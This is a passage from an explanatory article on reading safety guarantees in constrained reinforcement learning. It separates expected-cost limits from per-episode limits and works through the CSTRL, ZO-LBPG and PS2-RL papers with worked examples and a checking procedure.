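The same study also shows how a headline figure can overstate the typical result. The abstract claims reductions of up to 74% in violations, 89% in their size and 67% in average cost compared with an earlier method. These figures match a single setting in a parameter sweep on one task. In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison of the same two methods on that task, the reductions were about 35%, 55% and 39%. Picking the best of several results favors lucky ones. *RLDISCOVER* acknowledges this bias in its selected programs,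 which scored slightly lower on seven of nine tasks when retested.

Zhang and colleagues' main tables omit the worst seed and the worst episode. A paper should report the violation rate and average excess for every seed, so readers can see the worst one. Labels such as "safe" cannot replace these figures. Tomilin and colleagues, for example, mark an algorithm "100% safe" if its average cost is below 25 in every environment, even though its average cost on individual seeds could exceed the limit.

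Papers should also report the cost of the worst episode, especially when one accident would be unacceptable, and some do report their largest violation. They should include the number of test episodes, because the worst of 10,000 episodes will usually be worse than the worst of 100 from the same policy. CVaR depends less on the number of test episodes, so it is better for comparing papers, but it averages over the worst episodes and can still hide a single disaster.

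## How can a reader check which promise a result makes?

A reader has to check the constraint's formula, the theorem about it and the description of the tests to find out what a result guarantees. Abstracts and other people's summaries can leave out the conditions that distinguish a limit on average cost from a limit on the cost of every run.

### Why a second-hand description is not enough

Later descriptions of CPO show how this happens. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (Zaccaria, Sartor and colleagues, 2024) uses CPO to make faults in industrial equipment easier to identify. An agent that varies the control signals learns more about a possible fault but also disturbs the process, so FIERL maximises diagnostic accuracy while limiting how often the output strays too far from its target.

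Zaccaria and colleagues write that CPO has "theoretical guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction throughout all training". This sentence keeps the "near" that Achiam and colleagues sometimes omit, but it doesn't mention that the constraint limits expected cost, or that the theorem's allowance for error can be larger than any possible cost. A careful reader can learn the first point from the equations just before the sentence, which define the constraint as an expectation. Zaccaria and colleagues also warn that CPO's approximations can produce policies that break the constraint. But anyone who copies only the quoted sentence repeats a claim about all of training without saying that the constraint applies to average cost.

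The same paper describes its own constraint loosely. The formula is

E[Σₜ γᵗ × 1(output out of tolerance at step t)] ≤ d

where 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Zaccaria and colleagues call d the allowed violation rate. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, the weights γᵗ add up to 100, so a system that is out of tolerance 5% of the time scores 5. An engineer who wanted a 5% rate and set d = 0.05 would in fact demand a rate of 0.05%. The paper adds that with d = 0 the tolerance "must be enforced at all times". That is a correct reading of the formula, since this cost cannot be negative, but it does not describe what CPO achieves. In *AutoCost*, CPO still had some cost when its budget was zero.

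Summaries by language models add another source of error. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than those in the originals. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, even when told to be accurate. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people. Dropping "in expectation" from a safety claim broadens it in much the same way, though the study did not cover theorems about reinforcement learning, and current models may do better or worse.

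### The procedure

A reader can usually settle what a paper guarantees in eight steps.

1. Find the formula of the constraint. It usually follows the words "subject to" in the section that sets up the problem. Check which direction is safe, since some papers keep a cost below a budget and others keep a safety score above a threshold.
2. Read the formula from the outside in. P(C ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ is about single episodes, but P(E[C] ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ is about an average, although both begin with a probability. List everything the average runs over, such as starting states, prompts, actions, transitions or training runs.
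3. Identify the policy and the time. Look for "for all k" or "for every episode" in the theorem, and check in the listing of the algorithm whether the agent also runs other policies, for example to explore.
4. Find δ and the randomness it refers to. The proof normally begins with the events that may fail, such as an estimate falling outside its margin of error. If these events happen in training, δ is not a share of episodes. Check also whether δ covers all of training or only one round.
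5. List the assumptions, above all what the designer must know before training starts.
6. Compare the algorithm in the theorem with the one in the experiments. The differences are often in an appendix, as hand-tuned constants, approximations or a neural network in place of a table.
7. Read the test protocol. Note the number of seeds and episodes, how the researchers chose the policies they tested, and what they counted as a violation.
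8. Write the promise as one full sentence that names the probability, the policy, the quantity, the time and the assumptions. If a part is missing, go back to the step that should have supplied it.

The table lists phrases that have more than one meaning in this literature.

| Phrase | What it can mean | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| "Zero constraint violation" | expected cost within the budget for every policy, or only on average over training; no unsafe steps in a test | the definition of "violation" |
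| "Safe throughout training" | every policy has a safe average; every step is safe | the words after "for all" in the theorem |
| "Every executed policy" | each policy on its own; a random choice between policies, counted as one policy | the line of the algorithm that picks the policy |
| "With high probability" | few bad training runs; few bad episodes | the events that the proof allows to fail |
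| "Almost surely" | probability one for the trained policy; probability one for an ideal solution; a small chance of failure | any δ or infinite penalty in the theorem |
| "Stepwise" or "state-wise" | a limit on the average cost of each step; a limit in every state the agent visits | whether an E stands before the cost of the step |
| "Worst-case" | the worst episode; the worst model; the worst policy an update can return | the symbol under the maximum |
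| "Provably safe" | a proof about the system that ran; a proof about an ideal version of it | the assumptions and the implementation details |
| "100% safe" | no violation in any test episode; an average below the budget | the definition of the measure |

Three papers from 2026 show how the steps work. All three make strong safety claims in their abstracts, but only one limits what happens in every episode.

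### Zero violation with a coin toss

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents with several rewards, such as speed and low energy use. Its algorithm, CSTRL, looks for the best trade-off between the rewards while keeping costs within their budgets. According to the abstract, "every policy executed over T episodes incurs zero constraint violation" with high probability.

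The definition of violation settles the second step. If Vⱼ(π) is the expected total of cost j under policy π, and dⱼ is its budget, then

Violation(π) = maxⱼ max{0, Vⱼ(π) − dⱼ}

The formula averages over episodes before it removes negative values, so this is an expected-cost guarantee. Li and colleagues also cover "stepwise" safety, which also limits an average, the expected cost of a particular step.

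The third step brings a surprise, because of how the algorithm explores. The designer supplies a safe policy whose expected cost is known and below the budget. At the start of each episode, CSTRL tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to follow this safe policy or a new candidate, and then follows the chosen one for the whole episode. If u is a cautious upper estimate of the candidate's expected cost, c₀ is the expected cost of the safe policy and u is above the budget d, the algorithm picks the safe policy with probability

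ψ = (u − d)/(u − c₀)

Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each step costs at most 1, the budget is 10 and the safe policy costs 5. In the first episode the candidate chooses its actions uniformly at random, and nothing is known about its cost, so u = 100. The formula gives ψ = 90/95. The agent therefore follows the random policy with probability 1/19, or about 5%. Even if that policy costs the full 100, the expected cost is

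(18/19) × 5 + (1/19) × 100 = 10

This equals the budget, so the violation is zero. As data come in, u falls and the agent follows the candidate more often. It does so in a third of episodes at u = 20, and in every episode once u is 10 or less.

So "every policy executed" is safe only if the coin toss counts as part of the policy. After the toss, the agent may spend an entire episode following a policy whose expected cost is ten times the budget. In every episode, CSTRL also collects an extra run for each reward, and each run has its own coin toss. With three rewards, that makes four runs per episode. If the tosses are independent, the chance that at least one of the first four runs follows the random policy is about 19%.

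OptPess-LP repeats its safe policy until another policy meets the budget by itself. CSTRL explores from the start, but occasionally runs episodes about which it has no information. This is a poor trade-off when the risk is a collision in autonomous driving, which Li and colleagues mention in their introduction.

The δ in the safety theorem covers the risk of misleading training data, as it does for OptPess-LP. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a fixed number of steps, and a safe policy with known costs.

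Li and colleagues also cover the case where the designer has a safe policy but does not know its expected cost. The agent first repeats the policy until it has a good enough estimate. For a problem with ten-step episodes, a budget of 1, a safe policy with an expected cost of 0.5, a million episodes and δ = 0.05, the bound on this phase is about 58,000 episodes. All of these episodes are safe in expectation because the agent runs only the safe policy.

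If the designer has no safe policy either, the abstract's guarantee is "at most constant cumulative violation", but that constant can be large. With five states, two actions and the hidden constants and logarithms set to 1, the search for a safe policy can last about two million episodes, and the bound on total violation is about 20 million. The search then builds its "safe policy" by drawing at random from all the policies it has tried. Some of them may have been over the budget, as long as others were far enough below it. The rest of the algorithm therefore relies for safety on a policy that itself allows error cancellation again.

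The paper is purely theoretical, so there is no implementation to compare with the theorem and no test protocol to read. CSTRL returns a single policy that reproduces the average behaviour of all the executed policies. As written, it computes this average with the true transition probabilities, which matters to anyone implementing it because the agent does not know them. A user could instead draw one of the executed policies at random before each episode, which has the same expected cost.

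The full sentence for this paper is:

> CSTRL's guarantee applies when the problem is finite and the designer knows the expected costs of a safe policy. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data collected in training, every policy that CSTRL runs, and the policy it returns, keeps each expected cost within its budget. Each expected cost is an average over starting states, actions, transitions and the random choice between the known safe policy and an untested one.

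### Safe exploration with human feedback

In RLHF, evaluators may read responses from policies that are still in training. Some methods also show them responses from slightly altered copies of the current policy to learn which changes people prefer. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires all of these policies, including the altered copies, to satisfy every harmlessness constraint.

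Here the safe direction is upwards. Each constraint has the form

V(π) ≥ b

where V(π) is the expected discounted harmlessness score and b is a threshold. The average runs over prompts and responses. Suppose each response scores between 0 and 1 and the average must be at least 0.95. A model that gives perfectly harmless answers to 97% of prompts and answers that score 0 to the other 3% satisfies the constraint with room to spare.

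Chen and colleagues describe their requirement as "much stronger than constraint satisfaction on average", which could easily mislead a reader about what it promises. They mean the average over the policies that training produces. They are right that their guarantee does not allow one policy to offset another, but it still allows harmless responses to offset harmful ones.

Their algorithm, ZO-LBPG, keeps away from the threshold by maximising

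R(π) + η Σᵢ log(Vᵢ(π) − bᵢ)

where R(π) is expected helpfulness and η is a small positive weight. The difference Vᵢ(π) − bᵢ is the margin of constraint i. As a margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit. The push away from the threshold is inversely proportional to the margin, so halving the margin doubles the push.

The algorithm cannot observe the margins, so in each round it estimates them from evaluators' yes-or-no judgements and subtracts an allowance for error. It then compares responses from the current policy with responses from altered copies to find a direction of improvement. It limits the size of each update so that no constraint can lose more than half of its margin in a single update.

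Suppose that the current policy satisfies the constraint with a margin of at least m₀, and that moving its parameters by a distance μ changes V by at most Lμ. If the algorithm chooses μ no larger than m₀/(2L), each altered copy keeps a margin of at least m₀/2, so every copy satisfies the constraint on its own.

The theorem holds with probability at least 1 − Tδ, where T is the number of rounds. A reader could easily miss that δ covers only a single round. With 2,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, the lower bound is −99, so the theorem guarantees nothing. To guarantee a probability of at least 95% over all 2,000 rounds, δ must be at most 0.000025. The randomness comes from the sampled prompts and responses, the directions of the altered copies and the evaluators' answers.

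The main assumptions are these:

- The designer has an initial policy that meets every threshold with some margin.
- The probability of each judgement depends on the response's true score in a known way.
- Small changes to the parameters have a limited effect on the policy.
- Close to any threshold, some change to the parameters improves all the constraints that are nearly violated.

The sixth step shows that the experiments cannot have met the theorem's conditions. In the synthetic test, the initial margins were 0.52, 0.40 and 0.26. The algorithm converts a share of positive judgements into a score by inverting the function that links the two, which greatly magnifies errors when nearly all evaluators agree. With the test's discount factor of 0.85, scores can reach about 6.7 and errors can be magnified up to about 788 times. For the larger of the two sample sizes Chen and colleagues used,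 the theorem's formula gives a margin of error of more than 42, whatever the value of δ, which far exceeds all three initial margins. Reducing the sampling part of the error to an eighth of the smallest margin, with 95% confidence over the whole of training, would take about 16 billion responses per round instead of 2,048.

The experiments are still useful as tests of a practical version. Chen and colleagues ran 2,000 rounds with ten seeds on a synthetic problem with six states, three actions and three constraints. No policy violated a constraint, and the smallest margin of any altered copy was 0.048. A primal-dual method, run for comparison, violated at least one constraint in about two thirds of its rounds.

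In the second experiment they used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with three seeds. They froze the model and trained only eight added parameters, far fewer than in ordinary RLHF. The smallest estimated margin was 0.025, and helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74. The primal-dual method reached a helpfulness of 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies had a negative estimated margin. The Beaver-7B reward and cost models simulated human evaluators and also scored the results, so the test could not reveal harm that the cost model misses.

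The full sentence is:

If the initial policy's average harmlessness score over prompts and responses is above every threshold, and the assumptions about evaluators, parameters and sample sizes hold, then with probability at least 1 − Tδ the same is true of every policy that ZO-LBPG runs in T rounds of training, including each altered copy. This probability is over the sampling and the evaluators' answers in those rounds.

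### A limit on every state

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, put the expectation only in the objective. Their constraint is

xₖ ∈ S for every step k and every allowed starting state

where xₖ is the state at step k and S is the set of safe states. No average or probability surrounds it, so a safe episode cannot offset an unsafe one.

In one of the two main PS2-RL tasks, a simulated vehicle must follow a winding path while staying within 1.8 metres of its lane's centre and keeping its heading within 60° of straight ahead. The path swings out to 2.5 metres from the centre, so a vehicle that followed it exactly would break the 1.8-metre limit. PS2-RL obtains its guarantee in three stages.

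It starts with a small "base set" of states around steady driving in the middle of the lane, where a simple controller provably keeps the vehicle. The proof uses a measure of distance from steady driving that decreases under this controller, so the vehicle cannot leave a region where that measure is small enough.

Next, the method trains a backup policy to bring the vehicle into the base set. The training signal is βᴺ if the vehicle arrives after N steps without leaving the safe set, and zero otherwise. With β = 0.92, as in the lane task, the signal is 0.43 for arriving after 10 steps and 0.19 after 20, so the policy learns to recover quickly.

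The agent then trains on the actual task, with a projection layer between its neural network and the vehicle. At each step, the layer simulates what would happen over the next second if the backup policy took over. It works out which actions would keep such a recovery possible and replaces the network's proposed action with the nearest of them. During the simulated recovery, the distance to a limit may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left. If a distance h shrinks at a rate of at most 4h per second, then after t seconds

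h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−4t)

which never reaches zero.

The proof holds even if the backup policy is poor. If the vehicle can recover from its current state, the backup policy's action is always allowed, so there is at least one allowed action. Every allowed action leads to another recoverable state, so the vehicle never leaves the safe set. A poor backup policy only shrinks the set of recoverable states and makes the agent more cautious.

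Yun and colleagues assume that the dynamics are known exactly and have no randomness, so their theorem does not cover a gust of wind or a slippery road. Without randomness, the guarantee covers every run from an allowed starting state, but it may not hold if the model is wrong. They list uncertain dynamics and tests on real hardware as future work.

The allowed starting states are those from which the backup policy can recover in time. In the lane task, these made up about 33% of a grid of safe positions, headings and speeds, compared with 23% for a hand-designed backup controller. Some of the remaining states may be unrecoverable under any policy, but others only need more time. At 5 m/s, with three seconds for recovery instead of one, the set covered 98% of the states from which any controller could stay safe.

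The projection layer protects the agent during and after training on the task. It does not protect the agent during the backup policy's training. Those training runs end when the agent reaches the base set or leaves the safe set, so this stage belongs in a simulator.

The implementation also differs slightly from the theorem. The theorem requires safety at every moment of the simulated recovery, but the program checks only 21 moments in the lane task. It also solves for the nearest allowed action only to within a small tolerance. Yun and colleagues argue that, under standard smoothness conditions, frequent enough checks extend the guarantee to the times between them. The published results count violations only at the sampled steps.

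Their test protocol is unusually informative. They trained each method with ten seeds, used short trials to pick one version per seed, and ran each chosen version for 1,000 episodes. An episode counted as safe only if every sampled state stayed within every limit. In the second task, a simulated quadrotor had to fly a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a three-metre ceiling. SAC is a standard learning algorithm; the version tested here subtracts a large penalty for each violation.

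| Method | Safe episodes, lane | Largest violation, lane | Safe episodes, quadrotor | Largest violation, quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL | 100% | 0.00 m | 100% | 0.00 m |
| SAC with a large penalty | 100% | 0.00 m | 99.9% | 0.004 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.67 m | 100% | 0.00 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 76.94 m | 70.0% | 2.41 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 1.03 m | 58.6% | 1.79 m |

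CPO and SAC-Lagrangian had an expected-cost budget of zero. An exact solution would have been safe with probability one, so their unsafe episodes occurred because training did not meet that budget. On each task, both methods had at least one seed that was unsafe in every episode.

SAC with a large penalty matched PS2-RL's perfect safety record in the lane task, although no theorem guarantees its safety. A reader therefore cannot distinguish a proven method from a well-trained one by ten thousand episodes without a violation, which by the 3/n rule are still consistent with a violation rate of up to 0.03%. Any further assurance has to come from the proof and its assumptions. Model predictive shielding also uses a recovery policy to protect the agent, yet it broke a limit in 2.2% of lane episodes, which Yun and colleagues attribute to rapid switching between its controllers.

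The guarantee covers the neural network and the projection layer together. In another experiment, Yun and colleagues removed the layer from the best trained quadrotor policy, and it went through the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes, by an average of 0.49 metres at the highest point. The network had learned to rely on the layer, so anyone who copied the network alone would get an unsafe policy. They had started training from an earlier network that had learned to fly the loop without the layer. Adding the layer to that earlier network also made every episode safe, but further training with the layer reduced its tracking errors by 41% to 45%.

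The full sentence for this paper has no probability in it:

> The network and its projection layer together keep the system in the safe set at every step, during and after training on the task, whenever the system starts in a state from which the backup policy can recover in time. This guarantee assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and match the model exactly, and that the layer enforces its constraints exactly.
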